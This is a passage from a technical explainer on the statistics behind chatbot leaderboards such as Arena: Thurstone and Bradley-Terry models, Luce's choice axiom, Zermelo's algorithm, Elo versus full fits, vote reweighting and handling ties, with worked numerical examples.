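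If these influences are independent, their variances add. Say that varying answers contribute 1 to the variance of each chatbot's impression, varying prompts 1, and varying voters 2, for a total of 4. With a gap of 1 and no correlation, the better chatbot wins 64% of its battles. If the site then recruits voters with more uniform tastes and the total falls to 2, the better chatbot wins 69%, although neither chatbot has changed.

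*Psychophysical Analysis* describes a similar effect of practice. Practice reduces the dispersion, so a trained observer tells two lights apart more often than a beginner, even though neither light looks brighter to the trained observer. Since the dispersion is also the unit of the scale, a lead of 0.5 may not represent the same difference in quality on two different sites.

Some influences affect both chatbots in a battle, such as a voter's strictness or a confusing prompt. These shared effects raise r and largely cancel out in the comparison. The remaining effects favor one chatbot over the other, as a programming question does when only one of them codes well.

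Unlike the effects of moods, the effects of prompts also don't simply average out. A chatbot's scale value is an average over the prompts that visitors happen to send, so it changes when the mix of prompts changes, and more votes won't restore the old value.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested Case V on Arena's votes. They repeatedly split the votes at random, using one part to estimate the scores and the other to measure the misfit. They then compared the misfit with a threshold it would exceed only 5% of the time if the model held. When they included only the chatbots with the most battles, up to about nine of them, the misfit exceeded the threshold in roughly 10% of the splits. With 21 chatbots, it did so in around 60%. Unequal dispersions, unequal correlations and a divided public can all produce the same kind of misfit, so the test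 doesn't identify the cause.

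## The Bradley-Terry model and Luce's choice axiom

Thurstone's model needs a table of the bell curve to turn a gap between two scores into a win rate. The Bradley-Terry model needs only a division. It gives each chatbot a positive number called its strength, v, and sets the first chatbot's probability of beating the second at

v1 / (v1 + v2)

If chatbots A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 1, then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 85.7% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, as in the earlier example. Doubling all three strengths would not change these percentages.

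The model has a second form that uses scores. A chatbot's score s is the natural logarithm of its strength, which gives A, B and C their earlier scores of 2.20, 1.79 and 0. The first chatbot's probability of winning is then

1 / (1 + e^−(s1 − s2))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The two forms agree because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v1 gives 1 / (1 + v2/v1), and v2/v1 equals e^−(s1 − s2).

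The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, in a paper on rating chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Few people had worked on paired comparisons in the years between. Some writers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model because Luce also derived it, in 1959.

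### The product rule

The first chatbot wins with probability v1 / (v1 + v2) and loses with probability v2 / (v1 + v2), so its odds are v1 / v2. Multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C gives

(vA / vB) × (vB / vC) = vA / vC

because vB cancels. The result is the odds of A over C. This is the product rule.

Conversely, suppose the win rates among every three chatbots obey the product rule. We can take any chatbot as a reference and define each other chatbot's strength as its odds of beating the reference. The odds between any two chatbots then equal the ratio of their strengths, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The model and the product rule are therefore the same assumption. It is a strong one because, for 50 chatbots, just 49 adjustable numbers must determine all 1,225 win rates.

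The product rule can also be stated this way: for every three chatbots, the two possible circles of results are equally likely. If each pair among A, B and C meets once, one circle is that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and the other is the reverse of all three results. The first has a probability of 0.6 × 0.857 × 0.1 and the second 0.4 × 0.143 × 0.9, and both come to 5.1%. The rule would fail if voters tended to prefer A to B for its wit, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity.

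The mathematician Thomas Jech defended the rule in 1983 with an argument about indirect comparison, which Hamilton and colleagues retell. Suppose A and C can be compared only through B. Jech counts a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, and a win for C over A if C beats B and B beats A. He ignores other combinations. In the example, A gets a win 51.4% of the time and C 5.7%, so the odds are 9 to 1 in A's favor, as the rule requires. This is a sensible way to estimate the result when A and C have never been compared directly, but it gives no reason to expect voters who see both answers to agree with the estimate.

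### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's theory covers choices from a menu of any size, such as a website that shows three answers and asks for the best. Let T be the full menu and S a shorter menu made from it. Luce's choice axiom is

P(x from S) = P(x from T) / sum of P(y from T) over all y in S

Under Luce's axiom, when some options are removed, the shares of the rest stay in the same proportion to one another. Suppose voters who see answers from all three chatbots choose A 56.25% of the time, B 37.5% and C 6.25%. If A is removed, B's share under the axiom is 37.5 / (37.5 + 6.25), or 85.7%. The odds of B over C are 6 to 1 with or without A. Luce called this property independence from irrelevant alternatives.

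The strengths follow in one step. Define v(x) as P(x from T) multiplied by any positive constant. The constant cancels, which leaves

P(x from S) = v(x) / sum of v(y) over all y in S

Multiplying the three shares by 16 gives the strengths 9, 6 and 1. If S has only two options, the formula becomes v1 / (v1 + v2), so the Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of Luce's rule.

Luce justified the axiom by picturing a person who first narrows the menu to a shortlist and then picks from it. He argued that for a simple decision, the overall chance of picking x shouldn't depend on which shortlist the person used. He accepted that the chance probably would depend on the shortlist in complex decisions, where people sort the options into categories first.

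Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a different argument for Luce's rule. Suppose people are more likely to choose something from group A than from group B when each group is offered alongside the same alternatives. One might want this to remain true whatever those alternatives are. Gul and colleagues proved that if the options are varied enough, only Luce's rule guarantees this. Their result is a good reason to want the axiom to be true, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

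### Two recordings and two buses

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener prefers a recording of a Debussy quartet to one of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, and likes a second recording of the symphony, with another conductor, exactly as much as the first. The three recordings then have strengths of 1.5, 1 and 1. If all three are on offer, Luce's rule gives the Debussy a probability of 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%. The listener would switch from mostly choosing Debussy to mostly choosing Beethoven only because a second recording of the symphony was available.

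Later writers used buses as the example. A traveler is indifferent between a train and a red bus, and then a blue bus becomes available that differs only in color. The traveler would choose either option in any pair half the time, so Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third. But the new color is no reason to give up the train, so a more plausible result is 50% for the train and 25% for each bus.

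This problem can also arise when the options aren't near-copies. Gul and colleagues give an example with three airlines that also applies to chatbots. Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half for essays. One chatbot is good at both, another only at code, and a third only at essays. Against each specialist, the all-rounder wins half the time on the specialist's own subject and always on the other, so it wins 75% of the time overall. The specialists each win half their contests against each other. These win rates give strengths of 3, 1 and 1, so Luce's rule predicts that the all-rounder will win 60% of three-way contests. It actually wins 50%, because on every prompt it shares the votes equally with one specialist.

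In all three examples, the win rates for pairs obey the product rule, and only the three-way choices break Luce's axiom. The examples therefore count against using Bradley-Terry scores to predict which of several chatbots people would choose as their favorite, but not against the model on Arena, where voters see two answers at a time.

Economists changed the rule to deal with this problem. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* described nested logit, which adds a parameter between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the options in a group are. It gives these shares for the train and the two buses:

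| Similarity of the buses | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Luce's rule) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.9 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

As with the correlations in Thurstone's model, pairwise votes can't reveal the similarity, because every row implies a 50-50 split in each pair.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, kept Thurstone's normal noise but allowed it to be correlated between options. They found Luce's rule attractive because it is simple to compute, but considered its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

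One can defend the axiom as an idealization that has to be tested in each application. Luce had limited it to simple decisions and expected problems with staged choices, such as when a traveler first decides between train and bus and then picks a color. Whether two options count as copies also depends on who is choosing, since some travelers may care about the color. But the axiom is difficult to test. Luce calculated that a reliable test would need very large samples, and odds are especially hard to estimate for options people rarely choose. Gul and colleagues report that experiments have since found systematic violations.

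### The noise behind Luce's rule

Thurstone's theory of fluctuating impressions produces Luce's rule if the fluctuations are independent and follow the double-exponential (Gumbel) distribution instead of the bell curve. The probability that such a fluctuation is below x is exp(−e^−x). The distribution has a longer tail on the high side, so impressions far above the usual level are more common than impressions equally far below it.

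The psychologists Holman and Marley discovered this link in the 1960s, and *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof. Let each chatbot's impression be ln v plus double-exponential noise, which can be written as −ln Y, where Y is the waiting time for a random event that happens once an hour on average. The impression is then ln(v / Y), so the chatbot with the highest impression is the one with the smallest Y / v, which is the waiting time for a random event that happens v times an hour on average.

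Choosing the best answer thus works like waiting for the first of several alarms that ring at random. A's alarm rings 9 times an hour on average, B's 6 times and C's once. Of the 16 rings in an average hour, 9 are A's, so A's alarm rings first with probability 9/16. If someone switches off C's alarm, A's probability rises to 9/15, but the odds of A over B remain 1.5 to 1, as Luce's axiom requires. This depends on the alarms ringing independently, which is unrealistic for the two buses, since a traveler in the mood for one bus is also in the mood for the other.

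If the winner is the first chatbot whose alarm has rung r times, then r = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows the model approaches Thurstone's normal model. Hamilton and colleagues credit this result to Stern (1990).

In 1967, Thompson and Singh suggested why impressions might follow one distribution or the other. They assumed that an impression results from many small stimuli. If a person averages the stimuli, the impression follows a bell curve. If only the strongest stimulus counts, the impression typically follows the double-exponential distribution. A voter who weighs everything in an answer would then fit Thurstone's model, and one who reacts only to its most striking feature would fit Luce's, though few voters are likely to do only one of these.

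### Why pairs cannot identify the noise

A vote between two answers depends only on which impression was higher, so pairwise votes can reveal how the difference between two impressions varies but not how each impression varies by itself. Many kinds of noise in the individual impressions can produce the same distribution of differences.

The simplest example is double-exponential noise reversed so that its long tail is on the low side. The reversal does not change the distribution of the differences, so all pairwise win rates stay the same, but the shares in a three-way choice change.

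| Choice | Double-exponential noise | Reversed noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 60% |
| B over C | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| A over C | 90% | 90% |
| A from all three | 56.25% | 58.7% |
| B from all three | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| C from all three | 6.25% | 2.5% |

Yellott proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only double-exponential noise always gives Luce's rule when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. With pairs alone, reversed double-exponential noise also works, as do some much stranger distributions. The formula for one of them is at least a page long, and Yellott didn't expect anyone to base a theory of choice on it.

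The mathematician Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent quantities is normal, both quantities must be normal. Perfect pairwise data could therefore confirm Thurstone's normal noise, assuming the noise is independent, but could never confirm the double-exponential noise behind Luce's rule. Without that assumption, pairwise data can't confirm either one, because anything that affects both impressions equally cancels out of their difference.

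Yellott also looked for a simpler principle that would lead to double-exponential noise. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and then gets a larger menu with ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise, only the double-exponential one guarantees this for every number of cups. The drawback is that each of the ten identical coffees then has its own independent noise, so the person might like one and dislike the next. The same assumption makes Luce's rule fail with the two buses.

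### Logistic or normal?

For pairs, the practical difference between the two models is the shape of the curve that turns a score gap into a win rate. One way to compare the curves is to suppose that A beats B and B beats C at the same rate and ask how often A should beat C. The table includes a third model, proposed by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and the chooser's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level passes only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it passes both, the chooser picks at random, and if it passes neither, the chooser waits for the level to change.

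| A over B, and B over C | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Normal (Thurstone) | Threshold (Dawkins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

For closely matched chatbots, the logistic and normal curves are almost impossible to tell apart. In the first row they differ by 0.15 percentage points. Even if the two 60% rates were known exactly, it would take about 375,000 votes between A and C for this difference to reach two standard errors. In the last row, the logistic curve predicts 12 upsets in 1,000 battles and the normal curve predicts 5, so about 1,000 votes would be enough. But pairs that lopsided are the least useful for ranking, because it is already clear which chatbot is better.

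Yellott noted that all three models fitted Dawkins's many published pairwise results very well. A good fit to pairwise data is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how people choose. Once there are three options, the predictions of Dawkins's model differ from those of every model of Thurstone's type.

The logistic and normal models also both require strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two rates. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) compares this condition and four other consistency principles with people's actual choices. If votes violate the condition, switching from one curve to the other won't help.

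### Reasons to prefer Bradley-Terry

Since the fit hardly distinguishes the two models, the case for Bradley-Terry rests mostly on its mathematical properties. One is that, given how often each pair met, the chatbots' win totals contain all the information the votes hold about the scores, which statisticians call sufficiency. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that only the Bradley-Terry model has this property. To see why, suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A in one vote each. Reversing all three votes leaves every chatbot with the same number of wins, so a model that uses only win totals must give both sets of votes the same probability, which is the product rule.

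Because of this property, the Bradley-Terry scores for a given schedule depend on how many games each team won, not on which opponents it beat. Hamilton and colleagues describe a tournament in which five teams each play one another once. Team E's only win is against A, one of the two best teams, and D's only win is against E. The model gives D and E the same score because each won one of its four games.

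This is a good argument for the model in sports. Leagues normally rank teams by wins when every team plays every other, and the Bradley-Terry model extends this practice to uneven schedules. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because no such tradition exists and a researcher may well care which opponents a chatbot beat. If E regularly beats A but loses to everyone else, it may be very good at something A does badly, which the scores don't show.

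Another argument for the Bradley-Terry model is that, in one sense, it adds as little as possible to the information in the win totals. Many sets of win rates would give each chatbot its observed number of wins on average. Of these, the Bradley-Terry set has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest for a 50-50 contest and zero for a certain result. Suppose chatbots A, B and C play 100 battles per pair and their win totals are those expected from strengths of 9, 6 and 1. Win rates of 60%, 85.7% and 90% for A over B, B over C and A over C match these totals, but so do 65%, 90.7% and 85%. The first set, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, has the higher entropy.

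The weak point is that the model uses only the win totals, although Arena also has the result for each pair. Luce himself doubted that maximizing entropy was a suitable principle for theories of choice.

Ease of computation matters less than it used to, because standard software quickly fits either the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone curve to pairwise comparisons. It still matters for choices from large menus, where Luce's rule needs only addition and division, while correlated normal noise requires difficult integrals. The Bradley-Terry model remains easier to explain, since a score difference converts directly into odds.

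Hamilton and colleagues collect well over a dozen derivations of the model and see their number and variety as a sign that it applies widely. But they acknowledge that several of the derivations nearly restate the same idea. Anyone who doubts the product rule has reason to doubt all the derivations.

### What the scores mean if the model is false

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores at which each chatbot's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number. This holds even if the product rule fails. In that case, the scores still summarize how much each chatbot won against those opponents, but they don't correctly predict the results for individual pairs, and they depend on how often each pair was compared.

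Suppose that voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 80% and A to C 70%. Under the product rule, the first two rates imply a rate of 85.7% for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three. The following table shows the scores for two schedules, with C's score set to 0 and win rates that exactly match the voters' preferences.

| Battles: A-B, A-C, B-C | Wins for A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted rate for A over B |
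|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 130 and 120 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 54% |
| 100, 1,000, 1,000 | 760 and 840 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 42% |

A ranks above B under the first schedule but below B under the second, although voters' preferences are the same. Under the second schedule, the model predicts that B will usually beat A, but voters choose A in 60% of the battles between the two. Collecting more votes on the same schedule would only reduce the uncertainty around the same scores.

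Arena reweights the votes, which can make each pair of chatbots count equally. The scores then no longer depend on how often the site chose each pair, but they still depend on which chatbots are on the list. If a developer added several more chatbots like C, which do better against A than against B, B could overtake A even if every pair counted equally. Confidence intervals for such scores also need a method that doesn't assume the model is true.

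## Computing scores from votes

Maximum likelihood fits the Bradley-Terry model by choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters cast 100 decisive votes on each pair of three chatbots.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 70 to 30 |

In total, A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70.

If all three chatbots had the same score, every vote would be a coin toss, and this series of 300 votes would have a probability of 0.5 to the power of 300. Any other exact series would also have a tiny probability, so the useful comparison is how probable different sets of scores make the same votes. Scores of 0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C make these votes about 200,000 times as probable as equal scores do. No other gaps between the three scores make the votes more probable.

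### Why expected wins equal actual wins

Let p_ij be the model's probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j, and w_ij the number of times it did. If the votes are independent, their joint probability, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes. Its logarithm is

ln L = sum of w_ij ln p_ij over all i and j

The logarithm peaks at the same scores as the likelihood itself, and a sum is easier to work with than a product.

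To find the peak, consider what happens to ln L when A's score rises slightly. A vote that A won contributes ln p, where p was A's probability of winning, and the slope of ln p is 1 − p. A vote that A lost contributes ln(1 − p), which has a slope of −p. Each vote thus adds its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the probability of a win. Over all of A's votes, the slope is

A's actual wins − A's expected wins

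At the peak, this slope is zero for every chatbot, so the best scores make each chatbot's expected wins equal its actual wins.

In the example, B did exactly as well against A as C did against B, so B's score lies halfway between the other two. With B at 0, A at s and C at −s, the condition for A is

100 / (1 + e^−s) + 100 / (1 + e^−2s) = 130

An s of 0.4 gives 128.9 expected wins, too few, and 0.45 gives 132.2, too many. The solution is 0.417. The model then predicts that A beats B 60.3% of the time, B beats C 60.3% and A beats C 69.7%. None of these rates exactly matches the votes, because under the product rule two 60% rates imply 69.2% for A over C, but voters chose A 70% of the time. The fit spreads this small discrepancy over the three pairs, while keeping A's expected wins at 60.3 + 69.7 = 130.

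### Zermelo's algorithm

Trial and error is impractical with 50 chatbots. Zermelo's 1929 paper contains a simple procedure that uses strengths, the exponentials of the scores. Give every chatbot a strength of 1, calculate how many wins each should expect, multiply each strength by actual wins divided by expected wins, and repeat. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes the same step as

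new v_i = W_i / sum of N_ij / (v_i + v_j) over all opponents j

where W_i is the chatbot's total wins and N_ij the number of battles between i and j.

With equal strengths, the expected number of wins is 100 for each chatbot in the example. A won 130, so its strength rises to 1.3, while C's falls to 0.7. With these new strengths, A's expected number of wins is 121.5, still fewer than 130, so its strength rises again, by 7%. The table shows the strengths after each round, rescaled to keep B at 1.

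| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 1.423 | 1 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 1.478 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 1.502 | 1 | 0.658 |
| Limit | 1.517 | 1 | 0.659 |

The natural logarithms of the last row are 0.417, 0 and −0.417.

Hunter explains that the procedure works because each round replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. Maximizing this function therefore can't lower the likelihood. If finite scores exist, the procedure converges to them from any starting point.

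Zermelo's algorithm can be slow. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranged the algorithm's formula so that it reaches the same scores faster. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's algorithm needed 1,270 iterations on average and Newman's needed 12. On real data without ties, including data on wolves and American football, Newman's version needed 3 to 41 times fewer iterations. For a small number of competitors, Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope, is usually faster than either.

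### The same fit as a logistic regression

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gives the same scores. Each battle becomes a row of data with one column per chatbot. Arena puts 1 in the column for the chatbot shown on the left, −1 in the column for the one on the right and 0 in all others. The outcome is 1 if the left chatbot wins and 0 if it loses.

| Battle | A | B | C | Outcome |
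|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (left) beats B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A beats C (left) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regression finds one coefficient per column, and these coefficients are the Bradley-Terry scores. Arena says it uses the model partly because it is easy to add further columns, such as the length of the answers.

The software searches for the best coefficients step by step and stops when it is close enough, so the last digits can vary. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, the user eduagarcia asked why Arena's public code gave different scores from the March 2024 leaderboard. A member of Arena's team checked that the data and settings were the same and traced the difference to numerical error in the regression, which covered 511,252 battles.

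### Only differences have a meaning

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so their overall level is a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual choices, which are to make the scores add up to zero or to fix one chatbot's score at zero. In the example, the first gives 0.417, 0 and −0.417, and the second, with C fixed at zero, gives 0.834, 0.417 and 0.

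The choice of zero point matters when people compare leaderboards from different dates. If the average score is always zero, adding several strong chatbots lowers the scores of all the others, even though voters like their answers as much as before. Fixing one chatbot's score avoids this, but any error in estimating that chatbot's strength shifts all the other scores. The gap between two chatbots on the same leaderboard doesn't depend on this choice.

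### From scores to points

Leaderboards usually show points on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Those odds correspond to a score gap of ln 10, or 2.303, so one unit of score equals 400 / 2.303, or 173.7 points. A, B and C therefore get +72, 0 and −72 points. Arena also adds a constant, traditionally 1,000, to make the numbers look like chess ratings.

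Arena has described the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is correct only for scores in base-10 logarithms. With the natural logarithms used here, it would give A a lead of 167 points over B instead of 72.

| Lead in points | Odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |

A chatbot with a 10-point lead over another wins only about three more battles than it loses in every 100 decisive votes, a difference no individual user would notice. Even when the lead is 100 points, voters prefer the lower-ranked chatbot's answer more than a third of the time.

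Gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often small. In scores computed from votes that LMArena published in July 2025, the top chatbot had 1,124 points and the tenth had 1,061. That 63-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 59%.

### When there are no finite scores

Suppose a new chatbot, D, has won all ten of its battles, all against A. The probability of ten straight wins is 39% if D's score is 400 points above A's, 91% if it is 800 points above, and 99% if it is 1,200 points above. Every increase in D's score makes the votes more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and D's score is infinite. Software that doesn't handle this case will stop at a large score that depends on its settings.

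The mathematician L. R. Ford worked out in 1957 when this can happen. As Hunter explains, the scores are finite and unique if, for every split of the chatbots into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every chatbot to every other one. The three-chatbot example meets this condition because every chatbot has beaten both others.

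The condition can fail in two ways. One group may win every battle against the other, as D did, which pushes the estimated gap between them to infinity. Or the two groups may never be compared. If voters compared only A with B and C with D, the votes would determine the gap within each pair, but A could be 500 points above C or 500 below it without changing the likelihood.

The model can compare two chatbots through a shared opponent, so not every pair has to face each other. For the same reason, battles with retired chatbots still provide information about their opponents' strengths, so Arena keeps those battles in the calculation after removing the retired chatbots from the leaderboard.

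Meeting Ford's condition doesn't make a score reliable. If D wins nine of its ten battles with A, it leads by 382 points, but if it wins eight, it leads by 241, so a single vote changes the lead by 141 points. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes makes it unlikely that its leaderboards fail Ford's condition or that one vote changes a score this much.

### What a penalty does

Researchers can also keep the scores finite by adding a penalty for extreme ones. A common choice is to maximize

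ln L − λ × (sum of the squared scores)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An infinite score would now cost more than it gains. The penalty also fixes the overall level, since it is lowest when the scores average zero.

Newman's penalty is easier to picture because it has the same effect as giving every chatbot two imaginary battles against an average opponent, one won and one lost. If D has ten wins and no losses against average opponents, it now counts as having eleven wins and one loss, which puts it 417 points above average instead of infinitely far. The imaginary battles have little effect once there are many real ones. A chatbot with 600 wins and 400 losses against average opponents gets 70.3 points instead of 70.4.

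The penalty biases scores towards the middle, most strongly for chatbots with few votes. A very strong new chatbot will therefore score lower at first than it would without the penalty. This is usually worthwhile, because a new chatbot's extreme record is often partly luck. The penalty is more misleading when no vote connects two groups of chatbots. The squared penalty gives each group an average score of zero, so the leaderboard would show finite scores that look comparable across the groups but are not.

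### Elo updates one vote at a time

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which chess organizations update after every game. The formula for A is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win probability implied by the current ratings. K controls how much the ratings change. Arena used a K of 4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). With that K, if two chatbots have equal ratings, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. An upset would move the ratings further.

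In the Elo formula, the result minus the expected result is what a single vote adds to the slope of the log-likelihood. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, therefore describe Elo as climbing the likelihood one vote at a time. A full maximum-likelihood fit keeps adjusting the scores until the slopes from all the votes cancel out. Elo uses each vote only once, so later votes have more influence than earlier ones.

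Suppose A and B start with equal Elo ratings and A wins 60 of their 100 battles. With a K of 4, the final gap between their ratings depends heavily on the order of A's wins and losses.

| Order of the votes | A's final lead over B |
|---|---|
| A's 60 wins, then B's 40 | −17 points |
| B's 40 wins, then A's 60 | +109 points |
| Full fit, any order | +70 points |

In the first row, A ends up behind a chatbot it beat 60 to 40. Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If A and B battled only each other, A's lead would still fluctuate around its true value with a standard deviation of about 26 points, even after a million votes. With a K of 32, a common value for chess novices, the standard deviation would be about 75 points.

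*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of battle order by simulating 1,000 battles between two chatbots and repeatedly shuffling the results. The ratings were least stable when K was high and the true win rate was close to 50%, which is also when people most want to know which chatbot is better. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles made the ratings much more stable.

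### Why Arena switched in December 2023

Elo looked like a good choice at the launch because it can handle many players and rate a new one after fairly few battles. But LMSYS soon noticed that the ratings varied considerably. A small K made them steadier but kept new chatbots from rising quickly. The team settled on shuffling all the votes 1,000 times and averaging the resulting ratings.

Averaging the 1,000 ratings gave stable scores, but the team also used the spread of those ratings to measure uncertainty, which made the confidence intervals too wide. The intervals described the uncertainty of a single Elo run, including the noise from the order of the votes, most of which averaging had removed from the published scores.

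In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 chatbots, LMSYS replaced Elo with a full Bradley-Terry fit. It gave two reasons. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline, but most chatbots stay the same. Elo also lets people update ratings locally without the full record of games, which Arena doesn't need because it holds every vote. The average scores and the ranking barely changed. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which now reflected how many votes each chatbot had.

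The full fit relies on the chatbots staying the same, and LMSYS acknowledged that a company can change a commercial chatbot without notice. A Bradley-Terry score would then average the old and new versions, while an Elo rating would gradually move toward the new version's level. To reduce this problem, LMSYS began to score dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, which implies that the March version would win 57% of the time against the June version.

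This surprised the team, and the cause wasn't obvious. Arena had retired the March version at the end of June, so no votes compared it with chatbots added later. The visitors or their prompts might also have changed. LMSYS put the March version back to compare the two directly, and after about 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

Elo remains useful when the thing being rated changes. Arena has used an online version for RedTeam Arena, a game that rates players as well as chatbots, and players can improve with practice.

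### Reweighting the votes

When the product rule fails, Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often each pair met. In the earlier example, A ranked above B when every pair met 100 times, but below B when A and B each met C 1,000 times.

Chiang and colleagues remove this effect by reweighting, dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability that the site would draw that pair. In the example, the pairs with 1,000 battles are ten times as likely to appear, so each of their votes counts one tenth as much. A's 700 wins and 300 losses against C then count as 70 and 30, and the calculation gives the same scores as the even schedule, with A above B.

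If the product rule held exactly, both schedules would lead to the same scores given enough votes, so reweighting would be unnecessary. It would also make the scores less precise. The 2,100 votes in the uneven schedule have an effective sample size of only about 750 after reweighting, by a common rule of thumb. The 100 votes between A and B then carry a third of the total weight, so chance variation among them affects the scores more.

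On 23 July 2025, Arena introduced an improved version of this method that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It wanted to treat new chatbots, which have few votes, and retired ones, which can't collect any more, on the same terms as the rest. Arena reported that the change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking, especially on leaderboards with few votes per chatbot, such as the one for prompts with images. Arena also changed how it calculated the intervals that day, but the old and new calculations gave nearly identical results, so the reweighting caused the widening.

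According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. The scores are unbiased only as estimates of what they would be if every pair met equally often. That target is a reasonable convention, but it gives a lopsided contest between the best and worst chatbots as much weight as a close one at the top. Reweighting also cannot fully achieve it, because a pair that has never met has no votes to reweight. Nor does weighting pairs correct for who votes or what they ask.

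### Arena-Rank

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced an open-source Python package that calculates the scores on all of the site's leaderboards. The earlier public code was part of FastChat, LMSYS's software for running chatbots, and nobody had maintained it since Arena became a company. The new package includes the reweighting and the faster confidence intervals, and runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code. Its Apache 2.0 license allows anyone to use and modify it, including commercially.

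The package takes a table of the two chatbots and the winner in each battle, and returns each chatbot's score in points with a confidence interval. It can also include features of each battle, such as the length of the answers, in the regression. LMArena designed it for any kind of contest and included examples from professional basketball and the video game Super Smash Bros.

Publishing the code lets outsiders check the formula and try other assumptions, such as turning off the reweighting to see which chatbots move in the ranking. They can't reproduce the current leaderboard, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes. Running the package on published votes also doesn't show how Arena decided which votes to remove, because LMArena separated the package from the programs that prepare the data.

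## Ties and votes that both answers are bad

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, a win and a loss. But in the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, more than a third of the votes were ties or "both are bad". A researcher can drop these votes, count each vote as half a win for each chatbot, or use a model with a third outcome.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Arena's 2024 method counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). If p is the model's probability that the first chatbot wins, a tie adds ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. This term is highest when p is 50%, so every tie pulls the two scores together. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that operate computers, uses the same rule as a convenient approximation and recommends a separate tie parameter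 when ties are common enough to estimate one.

Suppose 1,000 votes on A and B give A 480 wins, B 320 wins and 200 ties. Without the ties, A wins 60% and leads by 70 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot gives A 580 wins to 420, or 58%, and shrinks the lead to 56 points. This smaller lead predicts A's wins plus half its ties as a share of all votes, rather than its share of decisive votes.

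If every pair tied equally often and had the same number of battles, splitting ties would shrink the gaps but leave the order alone. The order can change when some pairs tie more than others. In this example, A and B have each been compared only with C:

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
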